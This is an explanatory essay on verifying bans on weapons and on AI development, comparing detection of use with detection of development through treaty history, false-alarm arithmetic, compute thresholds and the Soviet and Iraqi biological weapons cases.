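# Verifying bans on weapons and on AI: detecting use and detecting development

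## What does it mean to verify a ban?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have mostly applied it to weapons. When two rivals give up a class of missile, or most of the world renounces germ warfare, each government wants a way to know that the others have kept their promises, and what it can check often determines what it is willing to sign. Calls for international limits on artificial intelligence have now extended the subject to AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that difficulties in checking compliance might cause such agreements to fail even if states could agree on the rules, and studied the history of nuclear verification to see how hard the problem is.

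### What a treaty can prohibit

A weapon passes through several stages before anyone fires it, and a treaty can forbid one stage without forbidding the others. The table gives an example for each act, most of them from *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

| Act | What it covers | An example of a ban |
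|---|---|---|
| Research | Study that could lead to a weapon | UN Security Council Resolution 687 (1991), which ordered the elimination of Iraq's weapons research facilities |
| Production | Making the weapon or its essential ingredients | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
| Possession | Keeping finished weapons | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987), under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles |
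| Testing | Trying the weapon out | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) |
| Transfer | Handing weapons, or help in making them, to others | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), under which nuclear powers may not help other states to acquire the bomb |
| Use | Putting the weapon to work on its purpose | Geneva Protocol (1925) |

Development in the broad sense means all the research, production and testing that bring a weapon into existence. Treaty texts often use the word more narrowly, for the step between research and production.

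Two short treaties on germ weapons show how far diplomats have separated these acts. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, formally the *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases*, covers only use in war. In it, governments accepted a ban on poison gas and extended it to bacteriological warfare. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war and so did not limit acquiring or stockpiling the weapons. Many governments also reserved the right to retaliate in kind against a gas attack, which required keeping a stock of gas.

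The League of Nations had already considered a wider ban in 1920. According to Zanders, its military advisers held that limits on peacetime production would not stop anyone using gas in war, and that forbidding laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani disagreed, arguing that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that manufacture was harder to prevent for gas than for guns. This was partly because many of the poisons used in the First World War also had commercial uses. Arms controllers now call such things dual-use, meaning that they serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

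The Biological Weapons Convention bans most of what the Protocol had still allowed. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the United Nations disarmament office, lists 189 member states, all of which have undertaken never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological weapons. The Convention does not restrict research. Goldblat (1997) suggests in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that one reason is that civilian research is difficult to tell from military research.

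The Biological Weapons Convention does not expressly forbid use. It relies instead on the Geneva Protocol and on the inference that a state that may not possess a weapon may not use it. In 1996 Iran proposed adding a ban on use to the Convention, but many governments objected, some because they feared reopening other provisions. Dando and Pearson (2016), in *The Fourth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, report that the members meeting in 1996 still declared any use a violation.

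Checking compliance with the Protocol means looking for an attack. Under the Convention, which included no mechanism for checking compliance, an observer may instead have to look for a stock of bacteria in a laboratory freezer and work out what the bacteria are for.

### How a verifier works

Caughley (2016), in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, divides verification into three steps: monitoring what a state does, analysing evidence of a possible breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred.

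Monitoring depends on signatures, the physical or documentary traces by which an observer can recognise an activity, such as the shock wave of an underground explosion or a purchase order for an unusual metal. The verifier compares these traces with the state's declaration, its formal statement of what it holds and where. If the two don't match and the agreement permits inspections, inspectors go and look. The final judgement is political as well as technical. Tulliu and Schmalberger note that governments decide whether a state has broken the agreement, even when an international organisation collects and analyses the data.

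Nuclear accounting shows the comparison at its simplest. A plant that handles plutonium reports its opening stock and every later change. The total is what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, calls the book inventory. Inspectors then check what is physically there, and subtract:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

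Suppose a plant's records show 500 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 497. Someone may have taken three kilograms for a bomb, or the scales may have been slightly off and some plutonium may still be in the pipes. The verifier has to decide how large a gap will trigger an alarm. If it sets the threshold high, it may miss a real theft (a missed violation), but if it sets the threshold low, it will sometimes flag an innocent activity as a violation (a false alarm).

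Verifiers of dual-use activities constantly face the problem of false alarms, which multiply when the prohibited activity is rare and innocent activities that resemble it are common. Suppose one of a thousand laboratories is making weapons, and a test has a 90% chance of catching a guilty laboratory but also flags 5% of innocent ones. The test would flag about fifty innocent laboratories, and fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

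A correct alarm can still come too late. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), written for the US Congress, gives the American test: Washington has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Timely detection, then, is detection early enough for others to respond before the violator gains what it wanted. It comes down to a sum:

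time to detect + time to agree on a finding + time to respond < time the violator needs

If a violator needs twelve months to build a weapon, and other governments need two months to agree that it is cheating and four more to respond, they must have the evidence within the first six months. Evidence found in month nine could be just as good, but the violator would finish the weapon before the other governments could respond.

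Opinions differ on how small a breach the verifier must be able to catch. Goldblat, whom Caughley quotes, found that most people accept some undetected cheating as long as its effect is negligible, while others consider any breach intolerable and insist on total verifiability. Caughley expects the stricter standard to apply to the abolition of nuclear weapons, because a state that secretly kept a few bombs after everyone else had disarmed would have an enormous advantage. For most agreements the looser standard is the realistic one, and the verifier can use it to decide where to focus its effort.

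Verification can be worth having even if it never catches a violator, because the risk of discovery deters some cheating and a wrongly accused government can use the system to clear its name.

### Watching from outside and inspecting inside

National technical means are the satellites, aircraft, radar, seismometers and similar instruments that a state uses to monitor another state from outside its territory. They do not depend on the observed state's cooperation, though many treaties add a promise not to interfere with them. Distance limits what they can show. They also raise a question of fairness in treaties with many members, since only a few states own good satellites and the rest have to rely on what those few choose to share.

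Routine on-site inspections are periodic visits to declared facilities and imply no suspicion. Challenge inspections take place at very short notice at sites that another party suspects. Inspectors can count, measure and take samples, so they can learn things that satellites can't detect, but they may also see things the host has good reason to hide. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access", which lets the host shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but then requires it to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts another way.

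During the Cold War, the choice of verification method shaped the bans. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In 1963 they settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, which each side could check by national technical means alone. Their missile agreements of 1972 relied on the same means. The two governments did not let inspectors in on a large scale until the INF Treaty of 1987. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how American inspectors sat outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what came out of a plant in Utah.

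Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, separate two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often conflate. The first is the IAEA's work within a state, checking that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Its main aim is to detect in good time any diversion of enough nuclear material to matter for weapons. The second is arms control verification, in which states, usually rivals, check the limits they have agreed with one another, such as limits on missile numbers or testing. Arms control verification has no standard form. Inspection under the INF Treaty was extremely intrusive, while the monitoring network for the comprehensive test ban is entirely remote.

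Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the IAEA model to computing within a single state. An agreement to limit AI development between rivals such as the United States and China would be different, because each would have military and commercial secrets in the buildings the other wants to enter. They also think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

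### Chips, training runs and thresholds

An AI model of the type now in wide use is a very large set of numbers, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that produces or improves the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers using data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. For AI, development means training a model and doing the research behind it, and use means applying the model to its purpose.

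Training and inference both run on specialised chips. The development Baker mainly had in mind relies on thousands of them. Companies house the chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often state a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The H100 is a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

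The size of a training run has its own unit. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total for a run is roughly:

number of chips × operations per second per chip × running time in seconds

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. A training run might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. At this rate, a thousand H100s would perform about 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) in thirty days. Ten thousand could do the same work in three days if they worked together as efficiently. A developer with more chips therefore leaves a verifier less time to notice a run.

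A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement's rules apply. Governments might, for example, promise to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To check such a promise, a verifier would have to know where the chips are. A data centre that a government has reported to the verifier is a declared site, and one that it has concealed is a hidden site. At a declared site, the verifier still has to check what the chips are being used for, which is called workload verification, because the same chips can run a permitted computation one week and a prohibited one the next.

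An AI agreement could in principle forbid any of the acts in the table, from research to use. Before choosing which to forbid, governments would need to know which acts leave traces that others can detect in time, just as they would for missiles or biological weapons.

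## Why is using a weapon usually easier to detect than developing it?

Using a weapon affects people, usually outside the user's own buildings and often outside the user's country, while development mostly happens indoors with equipment that also has lawful purposes. This difference makes a ban on use easier to monitor in several ways, though they may not all apply to a given weapon.

### The traces that use leaves

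An explosion sends a shock wave through air and ground, and poison gas leaves residue in soil and blood. In a war between states, these effects usually occur on the victim's side of the border, where the victim can collect shell fragments and samples without the attacker's cooperation. Use is harder to detect when a weapon's effects cover a smaller area. Chemical weapons tend to have quick, localised effects, as Axios' *Why allegations of chemical weapons use are hard to investigate* (2022) explains, so a government that gasses its own citizens can keep outsiders away from most of the evidence.

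Using a weapon also leaves victims and witnesses. Survivors, doctors and allied governments all have reason to report an attack, while the staff of a secret laboratory have good reason to keep quiet. Staff sometimes talk anyway, but verifiers cannot plan on it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount that outsiders learned of parts of Iraq's concealed weapons programmes only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Witness reports of an attack still need physical evidence to support them, because each side in a war gains by accusing the other.

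Using a weapon is usually easier to detect than developing it because few innocent events resemble, for example, a gas attack on a battlefield. Making a biological weapon, however, can look like many innocent activities. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses the term "distinguishability" for the ease of telling a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. Use can also be hard to distinguish, since the same spacecraft can dock with a satellite to repair it or to sabotage it.

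Some stages of development are easier to hide than others. Alan Crawford's introduction to *Verification of Disarmament or Limitation of Armaments* (1992), a volume from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists what an observer might see at each stage of a typical weapon's life, from research to disposal. The signs of research are laboratory equipment, electricity consumption, waste, and the staff's professional skills and publications. Nearly all of these are inside the building or under the state's control, and many look the same in a civilian laboratory. Crawford reports the view that limits on research and development cannot be verified in practice.

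Field tests are easier to see, at least for something as large as an intercontinental missile. Production usually happens indoors, but it is the one stage a state can't skip. A government can cut back on testing, or store finished weapons instead of issuing them to troops.

Crawford doubts that a total ban would make research easier to check by removing every legitimate reason to keep work on the weapon secret. Governments would still want to study defences against the weapon without publishing them, and the same results may have commercial uses.

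Development is also harder to detect because a developer who expects inspectors can stop work, clean the equipment or move it, while an attacker cannot undo an attack. Hiding a violation is even easier when it involves only software. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that if only software separates a permitted military system from a banned one, a state could update the software after the inspectors had left, far faster than it could build more missiles.

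### Rare violations among many innocent sites

When violations are rare and look-alikes common, false alarms swamp the correct ones, and a worked example shows which remedies would help. Suppose a country has 10,000 laboratories and factories that could plausibly make a banned weapon, and ten of them do. A verifier has a test that catches 95% of the guilty sites and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged site is guilty:

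P(guilty | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

The test flags nine or ten sites that violate the ban and about 200 that don't. Fewer than 5% of the flags are correct, so inspectors would have to visit about 22 sites for each real violation they found.

Even a test sensitive enough to catch every guilty site would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

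The verifier could also run a second test on the flagged sites. If that test were equally good and its errors were independent of the first test's, about nine guilty and four innocent sites would remain, which is a manageable list. But the errors would probably be related. A vaccine plant with large fermenters and sealed rooms looks suspicious in satellite images, purchasing records and electricity bills, all for the same innocent reason. The verifier needs a different sort of evidence, which often means sending someone inside.

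Suppose the same test is applied to use, and that over some years there are twenty incidents in which many people suddenly collapse with the symptoms of nerve-gas poisoning. Ten are attacks and ten are accidents with pesticides, some of which affect the body similarly. The test flags nine or ten attacks and, on average, 0.2 accidents, so about 98% of its flags are correct.

In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5. For the laboratories, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 21. For the poisonings, they start at even and rise to 47.5 to 1. Chemical attacks are also rare compared with all illness, but most illness doesn't look like nerve gas poisoning, so it isn't counted among the suspected cases.

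These figures are invented, and a real verifier would seldom know how many sites were in violation. The arithmetic still shows why a verifier can't fix the problem just by inspecting every site more closely.

### What inspectors see besides the violation

Governments often refuse to let inspectors inside a suspect building, even though a visit would settle many doubts. Coe and Vaynman address a related question, which is why rivals rarely agree to stay equally strong at lower cost when in principle they could. They argue that the access needed to verify such an agreement would also expose secrets that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by giving the other side enough access to see that it was complying.

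They express this in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. With the model's discount on future gains left out, the potential violator will comply if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches the effort if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the two states save by having a deal, G is what the violator would gain from being newly armed, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward the violator stands to lose, weighted by the chance that its cheating is discovered, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

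In a made-up example where S is 10, G is 60, λ is 0.1 and k is 1, the temptation is 5, and monitoring has to catch at least 44% of attempts in each period for the deal to hold. If the weapon is worth 90 instead of 60, the minimum rises to 78%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

If a state's own satellites and spies meet the requirement, the rivals can make a closed deal, the model's term for one without inspectors. If they don't, the monitored state has to allow inspections. Inspections raise τ, but past some point the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the agreement. The security requirement is that τ not exceed this point. If the minimum τ needed for monitoring is higher than this maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides.

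Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example of how inspections for weapons development can also threaten a government's security. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. A state with these fears may refuse inspectors even when it has no active programme. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it had something to hide.

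Monitoring use largely avoids this trade-off, because investigators can collect the evidence without getting close to the suspect's secrets. An investigator who takes blood samples in a hospital in the victim's country learns nothing about the attacker's air defences. In the model's terms, τ is already high without the attacker's cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe see the Geneva Protocol as a limit on only the most observable part of chemical and biological warfare.

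Investigators still need the accused government's permission if the attack took place on land it controls. Another government that publishes intercepted messages or satellite images as proof may reveal how it obtained them, which could make the next violation harder to detect.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the two states in their model would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This seems too strong for real governments. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that both sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the biggest influence on whether states want to give it up. The trade-off more convincingly explains which limits rivals accept once they want limits.

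Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never flags an innocent state. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished even if it complied. For dual-use technology, the rate could be very high. Under the test described above, an innocent country with 10,000 plausible sites would still have about 200 of them flagged. It would have to let inspectors into many of those 200 sites to show its innocence, and each visit might reveal a secret.

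### When use is hard to detect or development is easy

Evidence that an attack happened may do little to show who carried it out, which is the separate problem of attribution. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent in a victim's blood without learning who released it. Axios notes that Russia says it has destroyed its chemical weapons as promised, but that critics of the Kremlin have since been poisoned with Novichok, a nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union. A government can keep denying responsibility for a poisoning even when nobody disputes that it happened.

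Attribution is easier when the weapon's path is visible, as with a ballistic missile that radar can trace back to its launch site, or when only one side in a war has the aircraft to deliver the weapon. According to Scharre and Lamberth, states refrain from using banned weapons mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Attribution matters because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it can't respond.

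Evidence of use also tends to arrive after the harm. This may be tolerable for a single gas shell, since the victim and its allies can still act before the attacker fires many more, but it is plainly not tolerable for nuclear weapons. In a chapter of the UNIDIR volume, Sheel Kant Sharma asks how anyone could verify a ban on using them. A nuclear explosion would be easy to detect, but a verifier who waited for one would have failed. He therefore ties verification to what comes before use: the stockpiles, where states deploy and aim the weapons, and the command systems that could order a launch.

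Nuclear powers already have elaborate procedures to stop accidental or unauthorised launches, and the same procedures would serve a ban on using the weapons. Sharma concludes that the arrangements for deterrence are practically indistinguishable from those such a ban would require. They differ in political intention, which satellite images can't show. A ban on using nuclear weapons is therefore among the hardest to verify in advance, even though their use is about the easiest violation to detect.

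In some cases, harm begins before anyone uses the banned weapon or AI system, so the verifier has to detect its development. Daley applies this to an agreement that limits large AI training runs. He writes that detection after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

Other kinds of use are hard to notice. A germ released in secret causes an outbreak days later that may look natural, and a computer intrusion that only copies files leaves the originals in place. An observer who sees a bomb land can't tell from the crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

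Development can also be easy to detect. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the great powers' battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and British and French officials agreed that nobody could start building one in secret. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but failed to agree on any. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so checking a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had in stock. This contrast is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory because the countries and the period are the same and only the weapons differ.

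Long-range missiles show how a technology can move from one group to the other. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a freeze and failed, but in the 1970s they accepted limits that each could check from outside. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think it also mattered that the Soviet Union began to keep its missiles apart from its space rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, but military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and the same pads, so pictures could not show what a rocket was for. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in underground silos and went on launching its space rockets from large, well-known sites. The United States then stopped demanding inspections to tell them apart. Both changes probably helped, but better satellites alone would not have been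 enough while the rockets looked identical.

### Signatures, look-alikes and timing

The distinction between use and development is therefore useful only as a first guess. How well outsiders can monitor an activity depends on the signature it leaves, how many innocent activities share that signature, and when the signature appears. The table shows these three factors for some of the cases above and for missile testing.

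| Activity | Signature | Innocent look-alikes | When the signature appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas attack on a battlefield | Casualties with distinctive symptoms; residue in soil | Few | During the attack |
| Secret release of a germ | Outbreak of disease | Natural outbreaks | Days or weeks after the release |
| Sabotage of a satellite | Close approach by another spacecraft | Repair and docking missions | Shortly before the damage |
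| Flight test of a long-range missile | Launch, flight path and radio signals | Some space launches | Usually before deployment |
| Construction of a battleship | Hull in a dockyard | Few | Years before the ship is ready |
| Weapons research in a biology laboratory | Equipment, staff and purchases | Thousands of ordinary laboratories | Often years before a weapon exists |

A verifier wants a signature that is both early and distinctive, and the battleship is the only clear example in the table. The biology laboratory's signature appears earlier than any other except the battleship's, but it is too common to be of much use to a verifier. The gas attack's signature is distinctive but appears late.

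Even a perfect view of violations would not guarantee that a ban held. Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and sorted the conditions for success into two groups. One concerns whether states want the ban, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising they consider it. The other concerns whether a ban is feasible:

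- whether the line between permitted and forbidden conduct is clear;
- whether states are able to comply in practice;
- whether they can verify one another's compliance;
- how many states have to take part.

Violations of limits on bombing cities were easy to detect because everyone could see the ruins, but the limits still collapsed in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the collapse partly to the rules, which allowed bombing in some circumstances and forbade it in others and so were hard to follow in wartime. They find that simple prohibitions such as "no gas" have lasted better.

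Coe and Vaynman also describe improving a poor signature by writing the ban around something visible instead of the thing that actually worries people. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever their warheads, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. The drawback is that such bans forbid harmless things along with dangerous ones. In an extreme version that Coe and Vaynman mention, the great powers could have banned the production of all motorised vehicles, civilian or military, between the world wars. This would have prevented states from disguising tank factories as tractor factories, but it would also have deprived farmers of tractors.

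## How well have bans on biological and chemical weapons been monitored?

If developing a weapon is harder to detect than using it, the records of the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention should show it. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, was also running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

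### The Soviet programme

Some governments had wanted the Convention to include verification. In an article for UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), Jez Littlewood recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts without it, which the other negotiators had little choice but to accept. President Nixon had given up the American weapons programme in 1969, after his advisers judged that germ weapons had little military value. The Soviet leadership judged differently and, as Fidler (2004) notes in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, accelerated its programme in the early 1970s while the United States was ending its own.

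Much of the Soviet work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that the government set up soon after signing the Convention. Officially it made vaccines and other medicines, and it did make some, which gave its institutes a legitimate reason to have fermenters, sealed rooms and trained microbiologists. Biopreparat and the army's laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

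As early as 1975, American newspapers reported that satellites had photographed suspicious new plants. But vaccine factories also need cold storage and careful ventilation, so the pictures could not establish whether the plants were for weapons. Western analysts also had little idea that the civilian institutes were involved.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Reports of an accident at a military laboratory reached the West through Russian émigrés, and in March 1980 the American government asked Moscow for an explanation.

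The Soviet account, that people had eaten contaminated meat, was plausible because livestock in the region caught anthrax and people can catch it from their meat. Contaminated meat would have infected people through the gut, wherever it was sold, whereas a leak from the laboratory would have infected them through the lungs, along the path of the wind. Anyone with the autopsy results and the victims' addresses could have told the two apart within weeks, but the Soviet security police had taken the hospital records.

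The argument therefore went on for thirteen years. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present the meat story, and several American scientists found it persuasive, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the Convention. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it.

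In 1992, Matthew Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and asked survivors and bereaved families where each anthrax victim had been during the first days of April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from the autopsies, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team published its map of the cases in 1994.

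The work at Sverdlovsk breached a ban on development, but outsiders noticed it because an accident left the kind of evidence an attack would leave: a cloud, a cluster of victims and relatives who talked. That evidence could not prove a violation while the suspected government controlled the hospitals and the cemetery, and it did not show how large the programme was.

Britain and the United States learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described a programme far larger than British and American analysts had thought. The two governments confronted the Soviet leadership in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that they could explain only by weapons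 work, but their hosts insisted that it was for defence or medicine. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account.

The programme operated throughout the seventeen years between the signing of the Convention and Pasechnik's defection, and no outsider could prove it. Yeltsin ordered the work to stop in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits lapsed within a few years, before Western experts had entered any of the army's biological institutes.

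### Iraq under inspection

There were no inspectors in the Soviet case, but in Iraq in the 1990s inspectors had wider powers than any government has accepted by treaty. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and remove Iraq's biological, chemical and missile programmes. Its inspectors could in principle go anywhere at any time.

Iraq first declared that it had no biological weapons programme, then admitted to a small amount of military research. In 1991 inspectors visited Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed. Its fences and its distance from any customer made them suspicious, but they had no proof, and the plant stayed open for more than four years.

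The inspectors made progress by asking foreign companies what they had sold to Iraq and reading the invoices. They found that Iraq had bought far more of the nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Subtracting plausible civilian needs from purchases was a rough version of how nuclear inspectors subtract the physical inventory from the book inventory. Iraq could not explain the difference. On 1 July 1995 it admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied having put them in weapons.

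Five weeks later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The government feared what he would reveal, so it volunteered much of it first, including that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to crates of documents at a chicken farm. Coe and Vaynman use this defection as evidence that outsiders learned of Iraq's concealed programmes by luck. That is only partly true of the biological programme, because the inspectors had already extracted the first admission themselves, although this took them four years in a defeated country under sanctions.

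The United States later made the opposite error by believing a false report about Iraq. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, without witnesses and with few records, and inspectors could not confirm this. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had laboratories on lorries for making germ weapons. The claim came mainly from an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American officials had never properly questioned. After the invasion, American-led search teams found no such laboratories and concluded that Iraq had abandoned its biological programme in the mid-1990s. Curveball later admitted that he had invented the story.

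Defectors exposed the two largest secret programmes of the period, but their claims also helped to justify the Iraq war, over a programme that no longer existed. A verifier who relies on defectors therefore needs another way to check what they say. In Iraq, UN inspectors had returned in November 2002 and were visiting suspected sites without finding weapons, but the United States invaded before they had finished.

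### Why the verification protocol failed

After the Cold War, most members of the Biological Weapons Convention wanted to add the inspections it lacked. Government experts assessed possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and negotiations on a supplementary treaty, called a protocol, began in 1995 but moved slowly. The BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), which conducted the negotiations, produced a draft in which states would declare relevant facilities within a set number of days. The number of days, the organisation that would receive the declarations and the word "verification" were all in square brackets, which diplomats put around text they have not agreed on.

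By 2001 the chairman had a compromise text. Under it, members would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants each year, officials from a new organisation would visit some of them, and any member could ask for an investigation of a suspected violation. In July the United States rejected the text and said that further changes could not make it acceptable.

American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined violator, which could work at an undeclared site or at a declared laboratory with a convincing civilian purpose. A clean report on such a state could give other countries false confidence. The officials also argued that visits would harm honest states. Visitors to a defence laboratory might discover which germs the country could not protect itself against, and visitors to drug companies might learn commercial secrets. The American drug industry's trade association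 opposed routine visits.

Supporters, including most European allies of the United States, replied that the protocol did not have to catch every violator. A state that wanted enough germ weapons to fight a war would find large plants useful. If it had to declare those plants and explain them to visitors, it would have to hide the work in smaller, less convenient places. An investigation could also have settled a dispute such as Sverdlovsk while the evidence was fresh.

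The Iraqi case supports both sides of the argument over the protocol. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme largely by comparing declarations with other records, which the protocol would have made routine. But they had far greater powers than the protocol offered, and they still visited Al Hakam for years without exposing it. The Americans were probably right that the protocol would have missed a well-hidden programme. However, their standard, applied consistently, would also have ruled out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had ratified in 1997.

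Before the United States rejected the verification protocol, several other states had resisted intrusive inspections or used the talks to attack Western controls on exports of biological equipment. Littlewood writes in the UNIDIR volume that states which had been stalling became verification's strongest supporters after the rejection. By then the protocol had failed, so they could support it without consequence.

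### The current talks

Members did not formally return to the subject for two decades. They had agreed in the 1980s to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but Littlewood found in 2010 that most were not submitting them. Nobody checks the reports, and in a paper for the current talks, the United States points out that they "do not constitute verification".

The lack of a procedure also makes it hard to disprove a baseless charge. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, and became the first member to file a formal complaint with the Security Council under the Convention. UN officials said they knew of no such programme. The Council voted down Russia's proposal for an investigation, but Russia has kept repeating the accusation.

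Later that year, the members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda. The United States had suggested such a group the year before, according to CBW Events' coverage of the 2022 conference and its report series *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), by Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for many years. The group works by consensus, so any member can block its report.

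The October 2025 version of the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes a second group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures", but contains no inspection system. The second group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspected violations and whether any of this should be legally binding. It would report to the review conference after next, which Guthrie expects in 2032. Even if everything goes well, members will decide on verification 57 years after the Convention took effect.

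Delegates made some progress in August 2026. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India asked for language requiring equal treatment of all members. A small group led by the Netherlands found a compromise by borrowing phrases from the Convention's first article. By the end of the session, delegates had accepted almost all the points on what the second group would discuss. The secretariat calculated that they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. These agreements are provisional until delegates accept the complete report.

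Some of the hardest disputes remained. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, describes controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment as deeply contested. Only five working days were left to settle them, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

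CBW Events also reports that a few delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would serve better. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, because investigating alleged attacks would fall within its scope. Using the Protocol would mean giving up, for now, on checking development and instead improving the means of detecting use.

### The investigation of the Ghouta attack

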